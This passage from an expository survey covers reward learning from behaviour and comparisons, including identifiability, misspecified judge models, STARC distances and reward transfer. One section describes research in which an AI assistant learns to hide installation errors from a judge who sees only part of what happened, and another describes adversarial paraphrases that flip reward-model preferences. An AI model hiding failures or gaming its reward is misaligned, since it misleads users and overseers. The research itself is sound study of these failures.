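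One possible assumption is that people's expressions of regret reveal what they want. In the gift example, this implies that the person prefers the sword. It doesn't rule out the odd possibility that the person wanted the sword, meant to lie about it, and failed. Observing whether the person also tries to get the sword helps, because a planner that is rational about getting gifts but anti-rational about describing them is more complicated than one that is rational about both. Simplicity therefore gives some evidence against the failed lie, but only after we have used the assumption about regret to decide which gift the person prefers.

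People do not always mean what they say. For example, someone thanking a beloved relative for a present may not be sincere. An algorithm that uses expressions of regret to identify biases therefore needs to know when to believe them, and the exceptions could be as complicated as the biases themselves.

Reward learning from comparisons makes a similar assumption, that judgements are more trustworthy than other acts. This is reasonable because the beginner does not need to play chess well to say that she would rather have won, so comparing finished games removes most of the planning errors that affected her moves. The advantage shrinks when she compares positions in the middle of a game, because she then needs the skill she lacked when playing.

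Judges also have to understand what they see and answer with their real interests in mind. Some people who judged the robot hand misunderstood what they saw, and some who gave a thumbs-up to flattery did not have their real interests in mind. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) likewise notes that training on preferences assumes people state them rationally and in line with their long-term objectives, although bias and incomplete or inaccurate information can sway their answers.

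Another approach is to examine the decision-maker's internal algorithm. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand and matches his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. The two goals are opposites here, but they lead to the same action. Alice's algorithm would distinguish them, because she would either estimate her chances from the cards and bet if they are high, or estimate them from Bob's behaviour and bet if they are low.

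This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the algorithm represent. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short procedure that searches a program's code for one component that scores histories and another that uses the scores to choose actions. The procedure could find a reward function far more complicated than itself, so the assumptions would not have to be as complicated as human values. But it would find nothing in a human brain, and the essay leaves a version that works on people to future work.

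### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

If an observer knows what a person wants in some tasks, they can learn how the person plans from the mistakes made there, then use that to infer the person's goals in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on simulated demonstrators in small mazes, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some demonstrators planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Including noisy versions, there were 12 types.

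A neural network served as the planner, predicting the demonstrator's moves from a maze and its rewards. One method trained the planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained another 1,000 demonstrations. A second method used no known rewards. It started with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

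The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent would collect by planning optimally with the inferred rewards, averaged over all demonstrators.

| What the algorithm assumes about the demonstrator | Reward collected |
|---|---|
| Same planner as in tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Close to optimal, with room for adjustment | 86.4% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Same planner in every maze, but not necessarily a good one | 2.6% |

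The last row is close to an experimental test of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. When the network learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch, the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Yet it predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves in new mazes better than the network that started near optimal (72.4% accuracy against 63.6%). Accurate predictions of a person's actions are therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has inferred their goals correctly.

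Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed, because the neural network was an imperfect planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning algorithm with the right assumption collected 98.1% of the possible reward, while both learning methods collected about 87%. The experiments also involved no real people.

The method based on known goals makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the demonstrator plans the same way across tasks, but Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases for different tasks. The second is that somebody knows the goal in the training tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives chess as an example of a task with a known reward, but a chess player may not be trying to win. A parent may lose to a child on purpose, and an algorithm that took winning as the parent's goal would learn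 that the parent plans badly, then misinterpret the parent's behaviour in other tasks.

A bias that the observer knows about can even make goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which two rewards of different sizes lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

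### Answers from 2026

Two recent papers replace the assumption that people act well with assumptions about how they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who makes mistakes at first but improves, such as a viewer discovering which films they like. The mildest version of their assumption is only that the person's average loss compared with the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the person by treating the person's latest choice as the best one. But Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably learn how much better that choice is than the others.

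If the person also chooses in a noisily rational way, using estimates that approach the true rewards, an observer who fixes the zero point of the scale can recover the sizes of the rewards too. Assuming that the person improves would help with the chess player. If she stopped making the losing moves after a few games, that would be evidence that she wanted to win, because the assumption rules out the possibility that she wanted to lose and was getting steadily worse at losing.

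Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found a less encouraging result for people who misperceive outcomes. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the perceived outcomes. Suppose two options succeed 60% and 40% of the time, and the user recognises 90% of successes but mistakes 20% of failures for successes. The options then appear to succeed 62% (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) and 48% (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) of the time. An unbiased user with the same initial beliefs, whose options really succeeded at those rates, would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell which user is biased. In simulations, trained classifiers did no better than chance.

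Experiments can reveal confirmation bias, which makes a user discount failures of an option they already believe in. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user will soon abandon it, while a biased one will keep choosing it. In simulations, the two became easy to tell apart after 16 rounds when the observer could force the user to choose the option, and after 27 when the observer could not. If a user's misperception does not depend on their beliefs, the same experiment can reveal nothing.

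Biechy and colleagues did not test real people. They say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. Their experiment also succeeds only because they consider a narrow range of possible users. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how a person would react to every such experiment, but still cannot separate the person's goal from their mistakes.

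## How accurate the model of the judge must be

Behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases, so every reward-learning method must assume a model of the judge, and every such model is partly wrong. Most methods assume that people discount rewards by the same factor for each further step of delay and value a gamble at its average payoff. Skalse and Abate point to extensive evidence against both assumptions. People tend to discount more steeply over short delays than over long ones, and their choices often depend on an option's risk as well as its average payoff.

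Researchers disagree about how accurate the model of the judge must be. If a roughly right model gives a roughly right reward, learning from judgements is workable, and each improvement in the model also improves the reward. But if a slight error in the model can ruin the reward, the problem may be "practically insurmountable", as Skalse and Abate put it. Experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan partly support both views. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

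### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate compare two functions. The function f is the model that the algorithm assumes, and g is how the person really behaves. Each takes a reward function and returns a policy. The algorithm observes g(true reward) and looks for a reward function that would produce the same policy under f. The model f is robust to g, with a tolerance of ε (epsilon), if four conditions hold:

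1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. The learned reward is then always close to the true one.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), they are also at most ε apart, so the algorithm would do well if its model were right.
3. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too. The algorithm never meets behaviour that its model rules out.
4. The functions f and g differ, since otherwise there is no error to be robust to.

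The second condition excludes cases in which a person's habits happen to avoid exactly the rewards that the model cannot distinguish. Because the definition covers the worst case, a model fails if even one pair of reward functions breaks the first condition.

### The distance between two rewards

The definition needs a measure of how far apart two rewards are. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) provides one that depends on how the rewards rank policies. It puts each reward function into the standard form described earlier and divides it by its overall size, so that equivalent rewards become identical. Skalse and Abate's version then takes half the straight-line distance between the results.

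Suppose the coffee robot chooses a route every morning, and the hall, the carpet and the garden earn rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In this simple case, subtracting the average from each reward gives the standard form, which is 1, 0 and −1. Dividing these by their overall size, √2 (the square root of the sum of their squares), gives 0.71, 0 and −0.71. If an algorithm learns rewards of 2, 0 and 1 instead, the same steps give 0.71, −0.71 and 0. The straight-line distance between the two lists is 1, and half of that is 0.5.

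| Learned rewards for hall, carpet and garden | Distance from 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1.2, 0 | 0.06 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 |

A distance of 0 means two rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 away from any other. The reward 2, 0, 1 is also 0.5 away from the true reward, but it still gives the highest value to the best route, so a large distance does not always mean the agent will do the wrong thing.

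The distance between the learned and true rewards limits how much harm the learned reward can do. If policy B scores at least as high as policy A under the learned reward, switching from A to B lowers the true reward by at most a fixed multiple of the distance, measured as a fraction of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. At least one such switch always lowers it by at least a smaller fixed multiple of the distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other measure with both properties must match theirs up to constant factors.

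They also tested the measure on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. Its correlation with the return that an agent lost was 0.86, against 0.78 for EPIC, an older measure that ignores transition probabilities. The new measure is harder to use when states are continuous. In a test on a simulated robot arm, where exact opposites should be 2 apart, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of the correct 0. The estimates still put five rewards in the expected order.

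### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate began with a simpler test of whether the learned reward has exactly the same best policies as the true reward, or ranks all policies in exactly the same order. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the results for three models of a demonstrator.

| Assumed model | Best policies come out right if the real person | Whole ranking comes out right if the real person |
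|---|---|---|
| Optimal | fits the model exactly | (not guaranteed even then) |
| Boltzmann-rational | takes the best actions most often in every state | is Boltzmann-rational with any sensitivity |
| Entropy-maximising | meets a condition with no simple description | is entropy-maximising with any weight on unpredictability |

The optimality model is fragile because it assumes that every action a person takes is one of the best available. If a demonstrator sometimes carries the coffee over the carpet by mistake, the algorithm infers that the carpet is as good a route as the hall.

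Errors do less harm with the Boltzmann-rational model. With returns of 2, 1 and 0 and a sensitivity of 1, it predicts that a person takes the hall 67% of the time, the carpet 24% and the garden 9%. Suppose a real person takes them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. The algorithm wrongly ranks the garden above the carpet, but still ranks the hall first.

Assuming the wrong sensitivity does no harm if the person is equally careful everywhere. If they take the hall over the carpet 73% of the time, the algorithm infers a reward gap of 1 at a sensitivity of 1 and a gap of 0.5 at a sensitivity of 2. Every other gap is also halved, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the person is careful in the kitchen and careless in the garden, the algorithm can still learn the best route, but it may rank the other routes wrongly.

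Entropy-maximising and Boltzmann-rational models both describe noisily rational people, but mistaking one for the other can reverse which option appears better. An entropy-maximising demonstrator gets a bonus for being unpredictable, and so prefers to keep options open. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 1 and the end of the task, and another leads to a room with ten exits, all worth 0. With a weight of 1 on unpredictability, the room is worth ln 10, or about 2.3, to this demonstrator, and 2.07 after discounting at γ = 0.9. The demonstrator therefore takes the rewarding door only 25% of the time. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour would infer that the other door is worth 1.07 more, when it is really worth 1 less.

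Using distances instead of the yes-or-no test gives a general result for both noisy models. The error stays within ε only if the real person acts exactly as the model predicts for someone whose reward is at most ε away from the real person's. A bias is therefore harmful only when it makes people look as if they had very different goals.

### Wrong discounts and wrong odds

A nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate proved that the distance between the learned reward and the true reward can be 0.5 or more, however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one. This holds for every model whose predictions do not change under potential shaping, including all three in the table.

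The agent that can exit for 8, or take two steps for 0 and then 10, shows how this happens. At γ = 0.9 the long route is worth 9, so a noisily rational person takes it 73% of the time. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.89 and knows the exit's value looks for two rewards that satisfy

first step + 0.89 × last step = 9

Rewards of 0.1 and 10 fit, but so do 899 and −1,000. At the true factor of 0.9, the second pair makes the long route worth 899 − 900 = −1, so the exit looks better.

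The error in γ is only 0.01, but the huge last reward multiplies it. If every reward had to lie between −20 and 20, the same error would shift the long route's value by at most 0.2, too little to cancel a lead of 1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, provided the restriction doesn't rule out the true reward. A small error in γ matters more in long tasks because it compounds. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 and only 13% at γ = 0.98. Estimates of how steeply people discount also vary a good deal, so real errors may be larger than 0.01.

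An agent that trains on the learned rewards of 899 and −1,000 with the same wrong discount factor of 0.89 still takes the long route, because the errors in the reward and the discount factor cancel. The learned reward causes problems when somebody uses it with another discount factor or treats it as a description of what the person wants.

The theorem for transition probabilities is similar, and Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a slippery grid. Suppose a robot that tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight and 2 for each diagonal. An attempt to go right earns 1 on average under both, so if moves to the left earn the opposite amounts, the two rewards lead to identical behaviour. On a dry grid, where the robot never slips, it goes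 right under the first reward and left under the second. An algorithm that learned from the robot's behaviour on the slippery grid but assumed the grid was dry would conclude that moving straight right is good, even if the true reward were the second one, which penalises that move.

Few people have goals like that second reward. But the algorithm makes the same kind of error whenever it wrongly assumes that people know the odds. Someone who takes a risky road because they think it is safe will look like someone who doesn't mind accidents.

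### Small changes in behaviour

The broadest result covers models in which a small change in the reward makes only a small change in behaviour, as in both noisy models. Skalse and Abate prove that if the person's behaviour may differ even slightly from the prediction, none of these models can guarantee an error below 1, which is the distance between exact opposites.

Suppose the hall is worth 100 and the carpet 99.99. A Boltzmann-rational person with a sensitivity of 1 takes the hall 50.25% of the time. If the values were swapped, they would take it 49.75% of the time. A bias that lowers that rate by half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. Sampling error could also reverse it, since it would take about 150,000 observed choices to be confident which side of 50% the rate lies on.

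This counts as a complete failure under the theorem because the loss is relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is only 0.01 here. A person who is nearly indifferent loses almost nothing if the robot takes the other route. The failure is serious only if people care a lot about which route the robot takes but err so often that their behaviour hardly shows it.

The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee, but they don't show how large the error usually is. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, an algorithm that assumed the demonstrators were merely noisy, when most of them were biased, still collected about 80% of the reward. That is better than the most pessimistic reading of the theorems would suggest, but losing a fifth of the reward is still a large loss.

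### Reward or regret

For comparisons, the usual model of the judge says that people add up the rewards in each clip and tend to choose the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people look at regret instead, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If V is the highest return that an agent could still get from a state, and nothing happens by chance, then

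regret = V(first state) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(last state)]

The usual reward model of the judge applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two sums of rewards. The regret model applies it to the two regrets, with the lower one favoured:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / [1 + exp(regret 1 − regret 2)]

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and it starts five steps away, so V is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away. In the other it takes two steps away from the goal and ends seven steps away. Both clips have a sum of −2, so the reward model predicts that people choose each half the time. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people choose the first 98% of the time. Or suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet,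 and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost no points so far, but most people would prefer the second clip.

When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues judge each action by its expected result rather than its actual one. Buying a lottery ticket is then a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins. They acknowledge that people may sometimes judge by actual outcomes. They also acknowledge that the regret model assumes judges can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely in fields where the judges lack expertise.

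To test the models, the researchers taught people recruited online to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each step cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface. Coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On preferences held back for testing, the average cross-entropy loss, which is also used to train reward models, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses mean that the typical probability given to a person's actual answer was 50%, 54% and 57% respectively. The regret model fit people's preferences better than the reward model, but still left much about them unexplained.

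The two models' policies differed less than their predictions. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced a policy that drove the van nearly optimally. With fewer than about 90, the regret model did so more often than the reward model. The researchers had collected a second batch of clips solely to improve the reward model's performance, and without it the van did worse than one that drove at random. The reward model also needed a correction because comparing clips of equal length leaves a constant in the reward undetermined.

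A wrong model of the judge can still lead to the right policy. If people judge by regret but an algorithm assumes that they add up rewards, the algorithm will learn the negative of each step's regret as that step's reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake, using the technical name "optimal advantage" for negative regret. For the robot above, the learned reward is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. These are the true rewards of −1 with potential shaping added, using V as the credit for each state, since −1 + (−4) − (−5) = 0 and −1 + (−6) − (−5) = −2. Shaping does not change the ranking of policies, so the error is harmless in this environment, provided the free constant is fixed correctly.

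### Judges who see only part of what happened

Some errors in the model of the judge are not harmless, even when the judge reasons well. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study judges who see only part of what an agent does. Such a judge forms a belief about what happened and compares the expected returns under that belief. An algorithm that assumes the judge saw everything then learns the wrong return for each trajectory:

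learned return = average true return of everything the judge thinks may have happened

The main example is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the installation cannot succeed. Leaving the system alone is worth 0, a failed attempt with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed attempt with the error hidden is worth −6, because the user won't know what to repair. When no error appears, the judge thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant left the system alone and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so the judge expects a return of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. With a sensitivity of 1, the judge prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 98% of the time, and the algorithm learns that hiding the error raises the return by 3.8 points, when it actually lowers it by 1. The judge will prefer the hidden failure more often than not unless they think the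 chance of a hidden failure, when no error appears, is at least five in six.

The same judge undervalues good behaviour that leaves no trace. An assistant that quietly leaves the system alone also gets −1.2, because it looks the same to the judge. If it instead produces a long log proving it touched nothing, which takes up user time worth 0.5, the judge gives it −0.5. The algorithm therefore learns to prefer the log, although the user would be better off without it.

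Lang and colleagues call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. They prove that if each state always looks the same to the judge, any policy that is best under the learned return but not under the true return must show at least one of them. More comparisons do not help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data. The learned return would lead to the right policy if the judge knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about probabilities, but such a judge would have little need to observe the agent.

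A better model of the judge can help. If the algorithm knows what the judge believes, the answers sometimes determine every return up to a constant. In other cases, including this one, they do not. All that the algorithm can work out from the silent clip is that

0.8 × (system left alone) + 0.2 × (hidden failure) = −1.2

Values of 0 and −6 satisfy this equation, but so do −1.5 and 0, and the second pair makes hiding a failure better than doing nothing. Lang and colleagues also assume that somebody knows the judge's beliefs, which is a strong assumption when the judge is a person who has skimmed a thousand-line log.

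### Judges who are still learning

People's standards may also change while they judge. The labellers in the summarisation study had to learn through practice how to balance the criteria, so their early answers probably followed a different standard from their later ones. For noisily rational learners, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can simply use the overall frequency of each choice.

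Suppose a film viewer will eventually pick thrillers over comedies 73% of the time, which implies a gap of 1, but picks them only 40% of the time on the first 100 evenings. After 1,000 evenings, the viewer has picked thrillers 70% of the time overall, and the inferred gap is 0.83. After 10,000 evenings it is 0.98. Early mistakes fade slowly, and a project that employs many labellers briefly would collect mostly early judgements. The proofs also assume that people find out how good each choice was. A viewer does, but a labeller usually moves on to the next pair without finding out.

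### Judgements that flip under rewording

A judge's preferences may also depend on wording that should make no difference. The Bradley-Terry model can fit such preferences only by assigning different returns to answers that mean the same thing, and an agent trained on those returns would learn to use the wording the judge favours.

Changing the wording of two answers can reverse a trained reward model's preference between them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives the example of a person who writes that they feel better when drunk. The reward model at first preferred an answer that suggested breathing exercises over one that expressed gladness that the person enjoyed drinking. After a language model paraphrased both answers, the reward model preferred the second. In another test, the preference also reversed when the researchers added a warning to the better answer that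 it might be harmful or misleading, and a reassurance to the worse one.

To make the paraphrases, software found the words to which the reward model was most sensitive, and the language model rewrote them repeatedly until the preference flipped. The examples therefore show that such flips exist, but not how common they are in ordinary text. Reinforcement learning also searches for whatever scores well, so even rare flips can matter. They would occur even if the original human judgements had fitted the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, because they arise in the network that learned from those judgements. The added warning is weaker evidence than the paraphrase, because a sensible person who read it might have second thoughts too.

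### What the theorems imply for comparisons

Skalse and Abate's theorems are about behaviour, and only some of them apply to comparisons. Their general rule does, because their framework covers any data calculated from a reward function. A model of the judge works for a real judge only if that judge answers as the model predicts someone with nearly the same reward would. A wrong sensitivity is harmless for comparisons too, and near-ties are just as easy to reverse.

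The results on discount factors and transition probabilities depend on what people compare and how they judge it. Shaping changes the sums of rewards in short clips, so the proof about discount factors does not apply to a judge who adds up the rewards in such clips. That proof does apply to comparisons of whole trajectories, where shaping cancels out. The problem with discount factors does not arise for a chatbot that gets a single reward at the end of each answer, with no discounting. The proof about transition probabilities also does not apply to a judge who adds up rewards, because this judge sees what happened and does not need to know how likely it was.

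A judge who goes by regret compares each action with the best alternative, and neither shaping nor redistributing the reward changes that comparison. If Knox and colleagues are right that people judge this way, learning from comparisons has the same weaknesses as learning from behaviour. They also prove that unlimited answers from a regret judge lead to the right optimal policies even if the algorithm has to infer the discount factor together with the reward, because errors in the two cancel when the agent uses them together.

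### A measurement that could settle the dispute

The theorems don't establish how quickly the error in the reward grows, for real people, as the model of the judge gets worse. To measure this, researchers could teach people a standard that is known exactly, collect their comparisons, and fit a reward under each of several models of the judge, from crude to detailed. For each model, they would record how badly it predicts new answers and how far its reward is from the known one, measured both as a STARC distance and as the return that a trained agent loses. If the reward error shrinks steadily as the prediction error shrinks, roughly right models are good enough. If the reward error stays large until the predictions are almost perfect, the sceptics are right that roughly right models are not enough.

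The delivery study provides two points on that curve. With enough data, the models with losses of 0.62 and 0.57 both produced vans that acted almost optimally, which supports the optimists. But the study's subjects knew the payoffs in dollars and could see the whole map. A harder test would hide part of what happens from the judges, as in the software example, and use tasks in which they cannot easily recognise the best action.

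When nobody has stated the standard, there is no known reward to compare the learned one with. The nearest substitute is to have the same people judge again with more time, full information and expert help, and to measure how much the reward learned from their quick judgements differs from the one learned from their careful judgements. This would miss any bias that remains after careful thought.

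## Whether a learned reward holds in new situations

Even with a correct model of the judge, some ambiguity about the reward remains, and it is harmless only while the agent works in the environment where the algorithm learned the reward. People often learn a reward to use it elsewhere. A robot can act in a familiar kitchen by copying a policy, but in an unfamiliar one it needs to know what to aim for, which a reward function should specify. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train another car in another city. Economists also want models that hold in new situations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite Robert Lucas's argument that people change how they decide when a government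 changes its policy. To predict the effect of the change, a forecaster has to know what people want as well as what they did before.

### A gamble with new odds

Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble with even odds. One reward function gives 0 for either outcome of the gamble, and another gives 10 for winning and −10 for losing. The gamble is worth 0 on average under both, so with either function an optimal agent takes the safe option, and a noisily rational agent with a sensitivity of 1 takes it 73% of the time. The two functions differ only in how they distribute the same average reward over the next states, and no number of demonstrations at these odds can distinguish them.

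Now the chance of winning rises to 90%. Under the first reward function the gamble is still worth 0. Under the second it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the agent should take it. If the second describes what the person wants but the algorithm has learned the first, the agent gives up 7 points at every choice. A third reward function, with −10 for winning and 10 for losing, also fits the training data, and makes the gamble worth −8.

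Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this, which holds for any true reward function and any change in transition probabilities between training and later use. Suppose we choose any number for each action whose outcome probabilities change. Some reward function then produces the same behaviour in training as the true one, but gives each of those actions exactly the chosen number as its average reward in the new environment.

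The proof uses two equations. If winning gives a reward of x and losing gives a reward of y, then 0.5x + 0.5y must equal 0 to fit the training data, and 0.9x + 0.1y must equal the chosen number in the new environment. These equations have a solution because the two sets of odds differ. For example, the gamble is worth 1,000 if x is 1,250 and y is −1,250. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the odds change in enough states, a reward learned from behaviour is essentially unconstrained in the new environment. They mention robots that learn in a simulator and then work in the real world, where the physics is slightly different.

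The theorem allows rewards of any size, which makes small changes look worse than they usually are. If the chance of winning rose only from 50% to 51%, the gamble would be worth 0.02x, and it would beat the safe option only if winning paid more than 50 points. If we know that no outcome is worth more than 40 points either way, we can ignore such a change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume noisily rational demonstrators and rewards of limited size, and prove that a reward learned from a single demonstrator stays nearly right when the transition probabilities change a little.

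### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem also holds only if rewards can depend on the next state. If they could depend only on the present state and the action, gambling would earn the same reward whether the agent won or lost. That reward would have to be 0 in training and would still be 0 at the new odds. Cao and colleagues restrict rewards in this way, and Skalse and Abate point out that the restriction hides some of the ambiguity.

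Adding separate "won" and "lost" states, in which the agent collects 10 or −10 before the game ends, does not solve the problem for people who care about the outcome. Rewards then depend only on states and actions, but the agent has nothing left to choose once it has won or lost, so its behaviour still reveals only the average of the two payoffs.

Ordinary potential shaping is safer because its credits cancel along every route, which leaves the best policy unchanged in any environment with the same discount factor. But they cancel only if each step's reward includes the credit of the state the agent actually reaches. A reward that depends only on the state and action can include only the average credit of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities in training. That average is wrong once the probabilities change, which is why researchers who assume such rewards still find that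 shaping can make a learned reward fail in a new environment.

Comparisons avoid the gamble problem if the judge sees how each gamble turned out. A Bradley-Terry judge with the first reward function would pick a win over a loss half the time, while one with the second would practically always pick the win. Noisy comparisons of clips determine the reward for every step that can happen in training, but not for steps that become possible only later. For example, if the new gamble can also end with the agent losing its house, which never happened in training, the learned reward could give that outcome any value, because no comparison covers it.

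Comparisons give no protection if people judge by regret, because a win and a loss at the same odds then look equally good to them.

### Demonstrations from several environments

The equations in the proof also suggest a remedy, which is to watch the agent at a second set of odds. At even odds, an observer learns the value of 0.5x + 0.5y. Odds of 55 to 45 add the value of 0.55x + 0.45y, and the two equations together determine both payoffs. At 55 to 45, an agent with payoffs of 10 and −10 values the gamble at 1, the same as the safe option, and takes it half the time. An agent that doesn't care whether it wins takes it only 27% of the time. By a rough calculation, the observer would need about 50 choices to tell the two apart. At 51 to 49, the rates would be 31% and 27%, and the observer would need more than 1,000 choices. A gamble with three outcomes would require a third set of odds.

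Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that can choose the transition probabilities. They proved that it needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. If the learner has to pick from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

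Cao and colleagues showed that observing an entropy-maximising, noisily rational demonstrator in two environments can be enough to determine the reward function up to a constant added to every reward. With 20 states and 5 actions, a reward function consists of 100 numbers. The demonstrator's behaviour in one environment provides 80 independent facts about them, four for each state, which leaves one unknown per state. A second environment provides another 80 facts, and if it differs enough from the first, only the constant remains unknown. Two demonstrators in the same environment can also be enough if they discount the future at different rates.

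In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) check whether two environments differ enough by counting the independent equations. All 100 of their randomly generated cases passed this test, as did two versions of a ten-by-ten grid that differed only in how often the agent moved at random.

They also prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward when the agent cannot influence part of the state, such as the weather or the stock market. If a delivery robot has no control over whether it gets rained on, its behaviour cannot reveal whether its reward depends on rain. This ambiguity does no harm until the robot gains some control over whether it gets wet. Rolland and colleagues show more generally that a learned reward is guaranteed to give the best policy in a new environment exactly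 when demonstrations there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a grid with changing wind, demonstrations under four wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for other patterns, although the reward remained ambiguous.

These results assume that the observer knows the exact probabilities with which the demonstrators choose each action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that estimating these probabilities can lead to the wrong reward. In their example, an agent earns 1 per step in one of two states, but its actions have almost no effect on which state comes next in either training environment. The two environments pass the test as long as the effect is not exactly zero. But because the effect is so small, the opposite reward, −1 in that state, fits the behaviour almost as well. An agent trained on the opposite reward would avoid the good state once its actions had enough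 effect to do so. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how much two environments differ, since larger differences are more informative.

The latest work, from November 2026, is about choosing which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to collect. A robotics laboratory can easily change the weight or friction of an object, but each demonstration needs a skilled operator. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tested an algorithm that requests each new demonstration in the environment expected to provide the most new information. They gave it ten small random environments and 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert, then trained agents with the learned reward in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the loss in the worst of these, in hundredths of a point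 of return.

| What the algorithm learned, and from where | Training environments all very different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, from the most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, from each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy of the expert's policy, from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward learned from a single environment did worse in new environments than a policy that simply copied the expert's behaviour. This is evidence against the idea that a reward inherently transfers better than a policy. Rewards learned from several environments did far better than the copied policy when those environments all differed widely. When some were similar, the choice of environment mattered much more.

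In a second test with 100 mazes, the algorithm did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes that were impossible to solve. The expert could not reach any goal in these mazes, so it wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the other squares.

Villin and colleagues prove that if none of the available environments reveals some aspect of the reward, an error about that aspect remains however many demonstrations the algorithm gets. Their experts were simulated and followed the assumed model exactly, and the largest environment had 49 states. With real people, errors in the model of how the demonstrator behaves would add to the remaining error.

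### Mixed data and extra assumptions

When nobody can vary the environment, a second, complementary kind of data may do the same job.

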